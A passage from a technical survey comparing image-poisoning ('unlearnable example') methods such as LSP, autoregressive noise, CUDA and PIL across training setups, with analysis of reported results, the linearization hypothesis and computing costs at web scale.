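The three surrogate-free poisons lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points. Most of the optimised attacks did no better, but adversarial poisoning and SEP still worked, even though they were designed for supervised training. The comparison omits CUDA and class-wise random noise.

The result for LSP also holds for contrastive methods other than SimCLR. Ren and colleagues tested LSP with two others in 2023, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LSP lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and under one method accuracy was slightly higher than on clean data.

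The missing labels are only part of the explanation. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, tested optimised attacks under five training methods. One was supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pull the features of each class together. Another was FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that uses labels for only some of the images. They did not include a surrogate-free poison, but the results for error-minimising noise are informative because it too is linearly separable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2023 tests was as follows:

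| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | FixMatch | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59% | 94.75% | 95.08% | 90.59% | 91.18% |
| Error-minimising noise | 26.21% | 86.80% | 32.24% | 87.64% | 87.88% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 6.94% | 19.39% | 25.33% | 56.76% | 60.29% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 93.44% | 93.83% | 94.81% | 29.35% | 33.21% |
| TUE | 29.37% | 84.22% | 32.72% | 46.96% | 47.46% |
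| Transferable Poisoning | 8.98% | 30.85% | 32.60% | 17.14% | 28.39% |

Contrastive poisoning, which is error-minimising noise computed with a contrastive loss and no labels, had almost no effect when the trainer used labels. The 2023 paper proposes Transferable Poisoning, an attack that alternates between steps of targeted adversarial poisoning and steps of contrastive poisoning.

Supervised contrastive learning still reached 86.80% accuracy on data poisoned with error-minimising noise, even though a pattern shared by all images of a class should be a good shortcut for it. This is probably because contrastive methods alter the images much more than ordinary training does, with resized crops, colour changes and random greyscale. In the tests of countermeasures, greyscale conversion alone removed most of the effect of both LSP and error-minimising noise.

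In 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues computed error-minimising noise while applying contrastive-style alterations to the surrogate's images, so the noise had to work despite them. With ordinary alterations, SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy on the perturbed images. Adding greyscale alone lowered this to 58.7% and colour changes alone to 79.4%, while stronger crops alone raised it to 88.7%. Adding all three lowered it to 52.4%. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, the full method held accuracy to 7.5% or less under supervised training and each of four contrastive methods.

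A surrogate-free poison has no optimisation loop in which to add these alterations, so its maker would have to design a pattern that survives them, such as one that remains visible in greyscale. Even then, a pattern shared by a whole class would not help to distinguish images within that class.

Contrastive training also takes longer, running for 1,000 epochs in the 2024 tests compared with 200 for supervised training. But a trainer with enough compute can use it to recover nearly all the accuracy lost to LSP without knowing anything about the poison.

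### Starting from a pretrained network

Many people start with a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune it, adjusting its weights on their own images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested poisons in this setting in *When Priors Backfire*. They fine-tuned every layer of four ImageNet-trained networks and averaged the results over five runs. Their baselines included LSP but not autoregressive noise or CUDA. The table gives clean test accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

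| Poison | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10% | 86.48% | 88.39% | 87.17% |
| LSP | 54.20% | 65.00% | 55.63% | 62.66% |
| Error-minimising noise | 61.82% | 57.54% | 80.90% | 63.31% |
| REM | 74.46% | 85.06% | 63.32% | 61.05% |
| TUE | 82.72% | 85.68% | 87.67% | 86.30% |
| GUE | 23.17% | 71.42% | 45.77% | 72.31% |
| BAIT | 14.40% | 14.82% | 22.14% | 20.32% |

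GUE is an optimised attack that uses a noise generator, and BAIT is Li and colleagues' proposed attack. With random starting weights, the same four networks reached only 13.54% to 17.47% accuracy under LSP. Pretraining therefore weakened LSP greatly, but accuracy was still 21 to 33 points lower than with clean data.

LSP remained at least as effective as most of the older optimised attacks. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it reduced accuracy more than error-minimising noise did in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and network, and more than REM did in ten. TUE, which had transferred well to new datasets, barely reduced the accuracy of pretrained networks on CIFAR-10.

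Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained network relies less on the shortcut because it already has features that connect image content to labels. When they replaced pretrained layers with random ones step by step, the poisons gradually became effective again. The pretraining data also matters. On CIFAR-10 with LSP, ResNet-18 reached 60.64% accuracy when pretrained on CIFAR-100, but only 38.53% when pretrained on house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

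The training recipe may account for some of the resistance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a low learning rate of 0.001, and clean accuracy reached only 84.10% on ResNet-18, about ten points below ordinary training from scratch. A trainer might use a higher rate to close that gap, which would let the weights move further from their pretrained values and perhaps give the poison more influence.

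Like the random method, BAIT uses one pattern per class, but it optimises each pattern on a pretrained surrogate so that the pattern overrides the image. The pattern for "ship", for example, has to make the surrogate classify a picture of a cat as a ship. Random patterns and LSP only have to give the network an easier way to predict the label than the photograph does, and pretraining makes the photograph easier to use.

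### Frozen layers

A trainer can also freeze some pretrained layers and train only the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze the first convolution and the first block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. Their baselines included autoregressive noise but not LSP or CUDA, and they limited every poison to 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy after training from scratch, then after fine-tuning with the frozen layers.

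| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% → 64.05% | 4.19% → 63.48% | 5.89% → 60.77% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% → 65.19% | 7.42% → 64.27% | 8.73% → 57.18% |
| NTGA | 11.83% → 66.77% | 4.87% → 51.95% | 4.26% → 52.84% |
| REM | 17.25% → 50.42% | 11.33% → 40.66% | 16.51% → 49.35% |
| SSC | 12.34% → 32.96% | 5.58% → 24.39% | 9.92% → 31.56% |

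SSC, the paper's own attack, computes noise on a surrogate whose early layers must respond to perturbed images much as a pretrained network responds to clean ones. Autoregressive noise, which needs no surrogate, was the weakest of the eight poisons compared, leaving the highest average accuracy (about 61%) across three datasets and four architectures.

The effect of autoregressive noise depends heavily on which layers the trainer freezes. ResNet-18 reached only 12.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the last two of its four blocks frozen, but 79.27% with the first two frozen.

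Wang and colleagues attribute this to filtering by the frozen, pretrained early layers. These layers respond mainly to the patterns of natural images, which have most of their energy in gradual changes of brightness and colour. The perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail, so little of them reaches the layers that can still learn. They found that the features of clean and perturbed images stayed almost identical in the early frozen layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.98.

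For autoregressive noise, a more specific reason may be that frozen early filters cannot adapt to each class's rule, so the network has to detect the rule from the outputs of filters already trained on photographs.

If frozen layers filter perturbations by frequency, LSP might pass through them more easily than autoregressive noise, because its 8 × 8 patches contain much more low-frequency variation. Neither 2026 comparison tests this.

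Training on frozen features does not protect against every poison. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features of a vision transformer. Accuracy was 97.36% after training on clean data and 15.46% after targeted adversarial poisoning. The noise in this poison imitates features of a wrong class, so a network trained on photographs is likely to respond to it.

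### Other tasks

A trainer may want to use the images for tasks other than classifying whole images. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that models trained on perturbed images still performed well on tasks such as semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. This may be because a pattern that covers the whole image can indicate that the image contains a ship, but not where the ship is.

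Li and colleagues included LSP in a small segmentation test on Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of photographs with outlined objects. The score measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap, so a lower score means a stronger poison.

| Poison | Aeroplane | Bicycle | Bird | Boat | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 35.6% | 84.4% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| LSP | 41.3% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 46.9% | 57.1% |
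| BAIT | 40.0% | 49.0% | 60.4% | 44.6% | 53.5% |
| UnSeg | 30.5% | 16.4% | 58.6% | 19.1% | 40.4% |

LSP lowered the score somewhat in four of the five classes but raised it for bicycles. BAIT's advantage, which was large on pretrained classifiers, was only one to four points here. UnSeg, which was designed for segmentation, was the strongest attack in every class.

### Text

A data owner can build the same kind of shortcut from words. RegText, a 2024 method by Java, Shahid and Agarwal, inserts words into labelled texts so that the words predict the label while the meaning stays the same. It does not need gradients from the trainer's model.

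In text, an inserted word can act like a random class pattern. Suppose the owner of a set of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" adds the word "presently" to every positive review and "likewise" to every negative one. A classifier that counts words can then fit all the training data with two weights, one for each word. It fails on ordinary reviews, where these words are rare and unrelated to the writer's opinion.

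Java and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning GPT-4o and Llama models on such text made them less accurate than they were without fine-tuning. These models had extensive pretraining, so pretraining does not always protect a trainer from a simple shortcut.

The shortcut is also easier to inspect in text, because a word is either present or absent and can't be made fainter like a pixel pattern. A trainer could count how often each word occurs under each label and delete those that occur almost exclusively under one. This would expose both words in the film example. An owner could make the signal less obvious by spreading it over many words, but each word would then predict the label less reliably.

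## 2026: linear surrogates and a side-by-side comparison with optimised attacks

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, falls between the surrogate-free poisons and the optimised attacks. The data owner still trains a surrogate and takes gradient steps, but the surrogate is only a linear classifier, with 30,720 weights (3,072 × 10) for CIFAR-10. PIL builds on Yu and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier can predict the class from most perturbations.

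### How PIL makes its perturbations

The data owner proceeds as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier $f$ on the clean images for 30 rounds.
2. Start each image's perturbation $\delta$ at random values between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Take 30 steps of projected gradient descent, the same update rule as in most of the optimised attacks, to lower the loss below.
4. Subtract $\delta$ from the image and release the result with its correct label.

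The loss has two terms:

$$L(\delta)=\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big)$$

The first term, a cross-entropy loss, is low when the classifier predicts the label $y$ from the perturbation alone. The second measures how far the classifier's prediction for the released image $x-\delta$ is from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the first term dominates.

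The subtraction makes the two aims compatible. For a linear classifier, $f(x-\delta)=f(x)-f(\delta)$, so subtracting something that resembles the class cancels the image's evidence for that class. For example, a two-class classifier might multiply four pixel values by the weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and pick class A if the sum is positive. An image of class A with the values (0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) scores 0.6. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the perturbation most typical of class A is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which also scores 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5), which scores 0 and so favours neither class.

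A network trained from scratch on the released images can still predict the label, because every image of class A lacks the same faint pattern. But the rule it learns is wrong for clean images, where more of that pattern indicates class A.

### How close it comes to a random pattern

As with other linear surrogates, images of the same class get nearly the same gradient at first, so their perturbations should end up similar. Liu and colleagues tested how much the perturbations depend on their images by adding randomly chosen perturbations to clean test images. The poisoned ResNet-18 predicted the perturbation's class 96.36% of the time, compared with 17.97% for REM's sample-wise noise.

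PIL also worked without step 1, when the linear surrogate was left untrained. An untrained linear classifier has random weights, so the first term alone would push each class towards a random pattern of positive and negative values, much like class-wise random noise. When the trainer also rotated images, accuracy was 27.99% with an untrained surrogate and 18.15% with a trained one, so training the surrogate seems to make the pattern more robust.

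The second term contributes little under ordinary training. With the usual crops and flips, accuracy was 13.12% without it, 15.98% with it, and 90.71% with the second term alone. It helped under Cutout, where adding it lowered accuracy from 21.58% to 12.34%.

Chance may explain some of these gaps. The paper reports accuracies of 12.77%, 12.87% and 15.98% for the same PIL setting on ResNet-18. Accuracy also varies unevenly with $\lambda$, rising to 27.16% when $\lambda$ is lowered from 0.9 to 0.8, then falling to 21.78% at 0.7.

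PIL transferred well to other architectures. The five networks in the 2026 tests reached 12.77% to 20.32% on CIFAR-10 and 1.36% to 3.14% on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where ResNet-18 scored 2.26%. In 2021, LSP left four networks at 10.7% to 14.7% on an ImageNet subset of the same size. The training recipes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that PIL is the stronger poison when there are many classes.

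### The linearization hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear classifiers, which limits the complex features they can learn. On this view, deep surrogates produce the effect as a by-product, while PIL is designed to produce it directly.

They test the idea with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks a finished network with one step:

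$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The attack moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It relies on the gradient at the original image, so it works best if the network responds linearly to changes in the image. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of stronger linearity.

A fully poisoned network has almost no accuracy to lose, so they used mixtures. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half the images perturbed, and another on clean images only, in the same number as the clean half. Under an FGSM step of 1/255, the PIL mixture lost 44.40 points of accuracy and the clean-only network lost 28.00. The difference, 16.40 points, is the extra loss due to the poison. All eight poisons caused some:

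| Poison in half the images | Extra loss at 1/255 | Extra loss at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 25.44 points | 1.38 points |
| Autoregressive noise | 25.15 | 3.04 |
| NTGA | 17.50 | 10.50 |
| REM | 17.48 | 18.76 |
| PIL | 16.40 | 9.80 |
| LSP | 14.26 | 7.67 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.37 | 4.65 |
| SEP | 9.60 | 1.20 |

The extra losses are mostly smaller at 8/255 because that step also ruins the clean-only networks. At 1/255 they are probably too large to be chance, because the clean-only networks that should have been equivalent, those in five of the eight comparisons, differed by about five points, with losses between 23.19 and 28.00.

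The effect also grows with the share of perturbed images. When PIL perturbed 90% of the images, the extra loss at 1/255 was 34.99 points. Small shares gave less consistent results. Targeted adversarial poisoning caused an extra loss of 0.90 points when it covered 10% of the images and none when it covered 30%.

### Linearity or fragile features?

The experiments show that poisons make networks more vulnerable to faint changes, but vulnerability does not measure linearity, since two exactly linear classifiers can differ greatly in how easily FGSM fools them.

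If a classifier looks at a single colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM step of 1/255 changes its score by 0.004, far less than the typical spread of that value across photographs, about 0.25. A second classifier multiplies all 3,072 values by a pattern of +1s and −1s and adds the products. The same step changes its score by 3,072/255, or about 12. Image content makes that score vary by only about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, so the step can easily change the prediction.

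The second classifier is fragile because it adds up thousands of faint signals, and a network recognises most of these poisons in the same way. If a network has learned to respond to a pattern of 8/255, a similar pattern would easily change its predictions, whether or not the network had become more linear.

Other results from the same paper rule out the strongest form of the hypothesis, that the trained networks are linear overall. The network trained on the PIL mixture still classified 89.73% of clean test images correctly, whereas linear classifiers fit only about half of CIFAR-10. A network trained on autoregressive noise identified the class of the noise in 99.52% of test images, although no linear classifier can separate that noise perfectly. Any increase in linearity must therefore be local, applying to small changes around each image.

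Liu and colleagues also measured the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which a network's outputs change with each input value. Its singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to input changes in different directions. The largest singular value averaged 69.03 for a network trained on clean data and 72.76 for one trained on PIL, while the smallest more than doubled, from 0.334 to 0.799. Both increases again indicate greater sensitivity. A linear classifier has the same Jacobian at every image, so evidence of linearity would have to show that the Jacobian varies less from image to image.

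A more direct test would compare the actual change in the class scores with the change that the gradient predicts. If poisoned networks are locally more linear, the two should agree more closely than in a clean network.

One-Pixel Shortcut, which the 2026 tests did not include, could also help distinguish between the explanations. Its perturbations are linearly separable, so the linearization hypothesis predicts an extra loss under FGSM. But the network relies on a large change to one pixel, which a step of 1/255 barely affects, so the fragile-feature explanation predicts little or no extra loss.

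### The same poisons in three papers

Yu and colleagues (2021), Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) and Liu and colleagues (2026) measured several of the same poisons on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using no countermeasure beyond ordinary crops and flips. The table gives the clean test accuracy each paper reported.

| Training data | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.69% | 94.37% | 91.45% |
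| *Surrogate-free* | | | |
| Class-wise random noise | – | 10.03% | – |
| Autoregressive noise | – | 13.77% | 17.57% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 25.75% | 23.92% |
| *Optimised* | | | |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% | 7.96% | 19.11% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% | 24.56% | 24.82% |
| REM | – | 26.86% | 23.24% |
| NTGA | 33.29% | 40.78% | 30.22% |
| SEP | – | – | 8.94% |
| PIL | – | – | 12.87% |

Results for the same poison differ by up to 13 points, likely in part because the training recipes differ. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten twice. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and lowered the rate gradually. Liu and colleagues also lowered it gradually, but over 100 epochs and with a fifth of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

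Differences in perturbation budget do not explain the disagreement over LSP. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the original L2 length of 1.30 and still measured 25.75% accuracy, almost twice the 2021 figure. Liu and colleagues state a length of 1, which should have weakened LSP and raised accuracy, yet they measured slightly lower accuracy than Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did. They also say they used the official code, so the actual length may have been 1.30. Ren and colleagues measured 14.07% in 2023, close to the 2021 result.

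The papers probably tested different versions of adversarial poisoning. Both later papers used the targeted attack. Yu and colleagues used the best-performing setup, and their 6.25% matches to two decimal places the figure Fowl and colleagues reported for the untargeted attack. Yu and colleagues may have copied that figure instead of measuring it again.

Copying figures from earlier papers could make results look more consistent than they are. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives 13.20% for error-minimising noise, the same figure as in Sadasivan and colleagues' 2023 paper. The 2024 paper's figure for NTGA, 16.27%, is less than half the 2023 figure.

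The choice of checkpoint could matter even more. In the 2022 experiments on learning speed, test accuracy under targeted adversarial poisoning peaked at 57.30% and ended at 8.15%, so reporting the best epoch would move the attack from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Liu and colleagues tested their networks after the last epoch, and the low figures in the other two papers suggest that they also report last-epoch results.

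Despite these differences, parts of the ranking are the same in all three papers. Adversarial poisoning beat LSP and error-minimising noise, and NTGA was the weakest. LSP and error-minimising noise are close to a tie, with LSP ahead by 6.4 points in 2021, behind by 1.2 in 2023 and ahead by 0.9 in 2026. Autoregressive noise beat both of them each time it appeared.

Class-wise random noise has only one entry in the table, but its results are unusually consistent. When the noise changes every value by exactly 8/255, four accuracy measurements from 2022 and 2023, made by overlapping groups of researchers, fall between 10.03% and 11.64%. These results are as close to chance as those of any optimised attack here. Adversarial poisoning and SEP rank higher only if accuracy below 10% counts as a better result.

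PIL was stronger than LSP in the 2026 tests, but it also used a larger perturbation. Liu and colleagues report an image quality of 30.2 decibels for PIL, equivalent to a typical change of 7.9/255 per value and an L2 length of about 1.71. They did not test class-wise random noise at the same limit, which would be the fairest baseline. PIL has no room to improve on the 2023 result of 10.03% when the trainer takes no countermeasures.

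The ranking also depends on the crops and flips. Without them, the 2026 tests gave these accuracies:

| Poison | With crops and flips | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, original strength | 24.74% | 10.35% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 14.70% |
| LSP | 23.92% | 16.06% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 16.89% |
| REM | 23.24% | 21.36% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | 21.43% |
| NTGA | 30.22% | 27.60% |
| SEP | 8.94% | 28.43% |
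| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 19.11% | 35.90% |

Without crops and flips in training, all three surrogate-free poisons beat every attack that uses a deep surrogate, and SEP dropped from first place to eighth. But few trainers would leave out these augmentations, which also raise accuracy on clean data.

### CUDA under the usual limit

CUDA had a much larger perturbation budget than any other poison in the 2026 comparison. At its original strength, it changed each pixel value by about 21.87/255 on average. When Liu and colleagues capped every change at 8/255, accuracy rose from 24.74% to 87.45%, four points below clean training. Accuracy with the capped version was also at least 80% under every other augmentation they tried.

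The single row of pixels from the earlier explanation of CUDA shows how a cap can erase the signal. The original values were 0.2 on the dark side and 0.8 on the bright side. Filtering and rescaling brightens each of the four middle pixels by at least 0.05 under both filters. The cap reduces these changes to 8/255, or 0.031, so the two classes end up with identical images. In a real photograph, changes smaller than the cap would survive, but they would carry much less information about the filter.

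The result shows that CUDA's strength came from its unlimited changes. A class-wise filter designed for the 8/255 limit might still work, since this test only capped a strong blur. Autoregressive noise lost much less strength when its makers scaled it down to the same limit in 2022, leaving accuracy at 20.49%.

### What optimisation still buys

Optimisation adds little if the trainer uses the released images as they are. Its main advantage is greater resistance to image processing and changes to the training method. PIL and SEP kept accuracy below 20% when images were converted to greyscale, a step that defeats LSP, and REM was the strongest poison under adversarial training with a small radius. Some optimised attacks also work against contrastive learning and pretrained networks, where the surrogate-free poisons lose much or nearly all of their effect.

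Recent papers on optimised attacks do not always test whether a simpler method would have done as well. In 2024, Fang and colleagues listed LSP, autoregressive noise, CUDA and One-Pixel Shortcut as "model-free" attacks but tested none of them. They argued that such poisons are vulnerable to adversarial training because they are unrelated to the data's features. One-Pixel Shortcut is a counterexample, since adversarial training on data poisoned with it gave only 11.77% accuracy in 2023.

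*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code of 512 numbers describing its content and can rebuild the image from it. The method adds error-minimising noise to the code instead of the pixels, so the change looks like a shift in lighting or tone. ResNet-18 reached 10.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.98% for ordinary error-minimising noise in the same tests. The difference was much larger under adversarial training at 4/255, where accuracy was 17.11% with DiffUE and 76.95% with ordinary error-minimising noise. The paper compares DiffUE only with error-minimising noise and two of its variants. Without a defence, DiffUE's result is no better than the 10.03% that class-wise random noise gave in 2023, although its images may look more natural.

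In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. They estimated it from how often images with similar ResNet-18 features belong to different classes, then perturbed the images within 8/255 to increase the overlap between classes. No surrogate-free poison has been shown to raise the Bayes error.

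When every image was perturbed, ResNet-18 reached 28.12% accuracy, so this attack is weaker than LSP was in any of the three papers. But when Zhang and colleagues perturbed only half of the training images, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone, so adding the perturbed images lowered accuracy. With other poisons, the best an attacker can expect from such a mixture is that the perturbed images contribute nothing. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, networks trained on half-perturbed data reached 88.74% with LSP and 90.62% with autoregressive noise.

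Zhang and colleagues compared their method with error-minimising noise and one other optimised attack, but not with any surrogate-free poison. Their proof covers the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data, not the accuracy of a trained network, so the claim of active harm rests on the experiments. A plausible mechanism is that images moved towards other classes act like mislabelled examples. However, targeted adversarial poisoning also moves images towards a wrong class, and a half-and-half mixture with it still gave 89.79% accuracy in 2026.

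## Computing cost and what use at web scale requires

Three papers timed the generation of these poisons for CIFAR-10. In 2021, Tao and colleagues reported the widest gap between methods, with DeepConfuse taking 7,411.9 minutes (just over five days) and class-wise random noise taking 0.1 minutes. Training DeepConfuse's noise generator took nearly all of the five days, and the generator then perturbed the whole dataset in 0.4 minutes. The other four attacks they timed took 30.5 or 38.5 minutes each, including 25.9 minutes to train a classifier.

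Yu and colleagues made their measurements in 2021 on a server with one Tesla V100 GPU and an Intel Xeon E5-2667 processor. Liu and colleagues used an RTX A6000 GPU and a 32-core AMD EPYC 7543 processor for their 2026 paper. The table gives the CIFAR-10 times in seconds.

| Poison | 2021, Tesla V100 | 2026, RTX A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Surrogate-free* | | |
| LSP | under 3 | 2.50 |
| CUDA, capped at 8/255 | – | 9.11 |
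| Autoregressive noise | – | 15,230 |
| *Optimised* | | |
| PIL | – | 40.53 |
| Error-minimising noise | about 3,500 | 1,650 |
| SEP | – | 26,780 |
| Adversarial poisoning | about 4,100 | 40,140 |
| REM | – | 54,460 |

In 2021, LSP ran on a single processor core, without the GPU. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, Yu and colleagues measured more than 28,000 seconds for error-minimising noise, more than 30,000 for adversarial poisoning and still under 3 for LSP. The LSP figure probably leaves out some of the work, because the perturbations for about 130,000 photographs at 224 × 224 pixels contain roughly 20 billion values, which one core could hardly write out in three seconds. The timing may cover only generating the random numbers, before the program copies them into patches.

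### Slow methods and slow programs

Autoregressive noise took more than four hours to generate in 2026, nine times as long as error-minimising noise. A poison can therefore be slow to make even if it needs no surrogate network.

The delay seems to come from the program rather than the method. The program calculates 34 × 34 = 1,156 values for each colour channel of an image, or about 173 million for CIFAR-10. Each value takes eight multiplications and seven additions, so the whole dataset needs about 2.6 billion operations, which one processor core can do in a few seconds. The measured time is 88 microseconds per value, which suggests a slow loop in an interpreted language such as Python. Values within an image depend on one another, but the images are independent, so a better program could calculate the same position in all 50,000 images at once.

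The 2026 figure for adversarial poisoning also looks too high. Generating error-minimising noise took half as long as in 2021, which one might expect on a newer GPU, but adversarial poisoning took ten times as long. REM needs an estimated 7,700 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, so its 2026 time implies about 7,100 pairs a second. At that speed, adversarial poisoning with a single start would take 34 minutes instead of 11 hours. Tao and colleagues' similar attack, P1, took 38.5 minutes in 2021. The official code, which Liu and colleagues ran, may restart the search many times.

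None of the three papers reports a running time for One-Pixel Shortcut. For each class in CIFAR-10, its search compares 8,192 candidates with 5,000 images. That is about 410 million comparisons across all ten classes, which an efficient program should finish within minutes.

### How the cost grows

Yu and colleagues also compared how the cost grows with the size of the data. They give LSP's cost as

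$$O\!\left(\frac{nd}{p^2}\right)$$

and that of the optimised attacks as

$$O\big(nTL(dw+w^2)\big).$$

The notation $O$ leaves out constant factors. In both formulas, $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of colour values per image. In the LSP formula, $p$ is the side of a patch in pixels, so each image needs roughly $d/p^2$ random numbers. In the other formula, $T$ is the number of steps used to compute the noise, $L$ is the number of layers in the surrogate and $w$ is the number of units in each layer. One forward and backward pass over the dataset takes on the order of $nL(dw+w^2)$ operations, and the attack repeats it $T$ times.

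For a CIFAR-10 image with 8 × 8 patches and a surrogate with 18 layers of 512 units that runs for 250 steps, the formulas give 48 operations for LSP and about 8.3 billion for the optimised attack, a ratio of about 170 million. The times measured in 2021 differed by a factor of at least 1,400. The formulas are a poor guide to the actual difference in time because a GPU does thousands of operations at once and the LSP program has overheads that the formula omits.

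The formula for LSP also appears to give too few operations. The generator draws $m$ numbers for each image and multiplies them by an $m \times m$ matrix, which takes $m^2$ operations rather than $m$. The difference hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where $m$ is 25 if the colour channels share their numbers. At 224 × 224 pixels, $m$ is 841 and the multiplication takes about 707,000 operations.

For a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, $m$ would be 188,376, and the matrix for a single class would take up about 142 gigabytes. The owner would have to use larger patches or drop the variation within each class. The owner would need larger patches anyway if the trainer shrinks photographs before training. Shrinking the shorter side from 3,000 to 224 pixels reduces an 8-pixel patch to a width of 0.6 pixels, and LSP noise without patches did not work in 2021.

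### A billion images

The next table gives estimated computing times for a billion images, calculated by multiplying the 2026 times by 20,000. This assumes that the images are as small as CIFAR-10's and that computing time grows in proportion to the number of images.

| Poison | Time on one machine |
|---|---|
| LSP | 14 hours |
| CUDA, capped at 8/255 | 2.1 days |
| PIL | 9.4 days |
| Error-minimising noise | 1.0 year |
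| Autoregressive noise, with the same program | 9.7 years |
| SEP | 17 years |
| Adversarial poisoning | 25 years |
| REM | 34.5 years |

A large company could run any of these methods, since even REM would take less than two weeks on 1,000 GPUs. Needing little computation matters more for people without a GPU, for instance when an app has to perturb photographs on a phone.

Some optimised attacks also include computation that is done only once, regardless of the number of images. At the speed Tao and colleagues measured in 2021, DeepConfuse's trained generator could perturb a billion images in 5.6 days, or about 11 days including training. An optimised class-wise pattern takes even less time, because the owner computes it once and then adds it to any number of images. Tao and colleagues' class-wise attacks took 30.5 minutes for ten classes. Using random patterns instead would save that half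 hour once, regardless of the number of images.

The estimates leave out several costs:

- **Resolution.** A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If time grows in proportion, LSP would take four weeks instead of 14 hours. A 12-megapixel photograph has almost 12,000 times as many values.
- **Decoding and saving.** If opening and saving a photograph takes 10 milliseconds, a billion photographs take 116 days on one core, about 200 times as long as generating the LSP noise.
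- **Storage.** At 100 kilobytes per photograph, a second copy of the collection would fill 100 terabytes.

Decoding and storage cost the same whichever poison the owner chooses, so with real photographs they could outweigh the savings from a faster generator.

A billion images is also far beyond the scale of the experiments. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list ImageNet as the largest dataset for LSP, One-Pixel Shortcut and CUDA, and CIFAR-10 as the largest for autoregressive noise. The full ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so a billion is nearly 800 times as many.

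Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested One-Pixel Shortcut on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and ResNet-18 reached 56.86% accuracy, compared with 63.42% on clean data. The 2022 paper that introduced the attack reported 9.68% on a 100-class subset. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained with data augmentation, since cropping and resizing a photograph moves or blurs the altered pixel.

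### Labels

To add a class-wise pattern, the owner has to know the class of each image. Most photographs on the web, unlike those in CIFAR-10, come without labels, and the owner cannot know which labels a future trainer will use. A trainer could label a photograph of a dog on a beach "dog", "Labrador", "beach" or "outdoors".

Suppose the owner uses one pattern for dogs and another for cats. If the trainer's classes are broader, such as animals and vehicles, the patterns still predict the label because both mark animals. If the classes are narrower, such as breeds of dog, every breed has the same pattern, and the network has to learn from the content of the photographs to tell them apart. If the trainer sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, the patterns predict the label only to the extent that people photograph one animal indoors more often than the other.

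An owner could label the photographs automatically with an existing classifier, but running a neural network on every image would take far longer than generating LSP noise. Zhang and colleagues also describe an optimised attack called Unlearnable Cluster, which needs no labels but groups images by their features, and this also requires a network. Neither approach would make class-wise patterns effective against training without labels, where the surrogate-free poisons barely lowered accuracy.

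### Agreement among owners

In the standard experiments, one owner controls the whole dataset, and all images of a class share a pattern or a rule. On the web, the images of a class come from many unrelated people. If each person draws a different random pattern for cats, the patterns partly cancel when averaged over the class. With 100 people contributing equal numbers of cat images, the average pattern has only a tenth of the magnitude that a shared one would have.

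In the extreme case where everyone contributes one photograph, the random noise is drawn separately for each image and does little harm. A contributor with thousands of photographs per class might still create a shortcut, because a network could learn that person's patterns, but the shortcut would apply only to their own images.

People could coordinate without contacting each other if a public standard specified how to compute a pattern from a class's name. But the trainer could then compute the same pattern and subtract it from every image. A platform that perturbs its users' uploads would avoid this problem by keeping the patterns secret.

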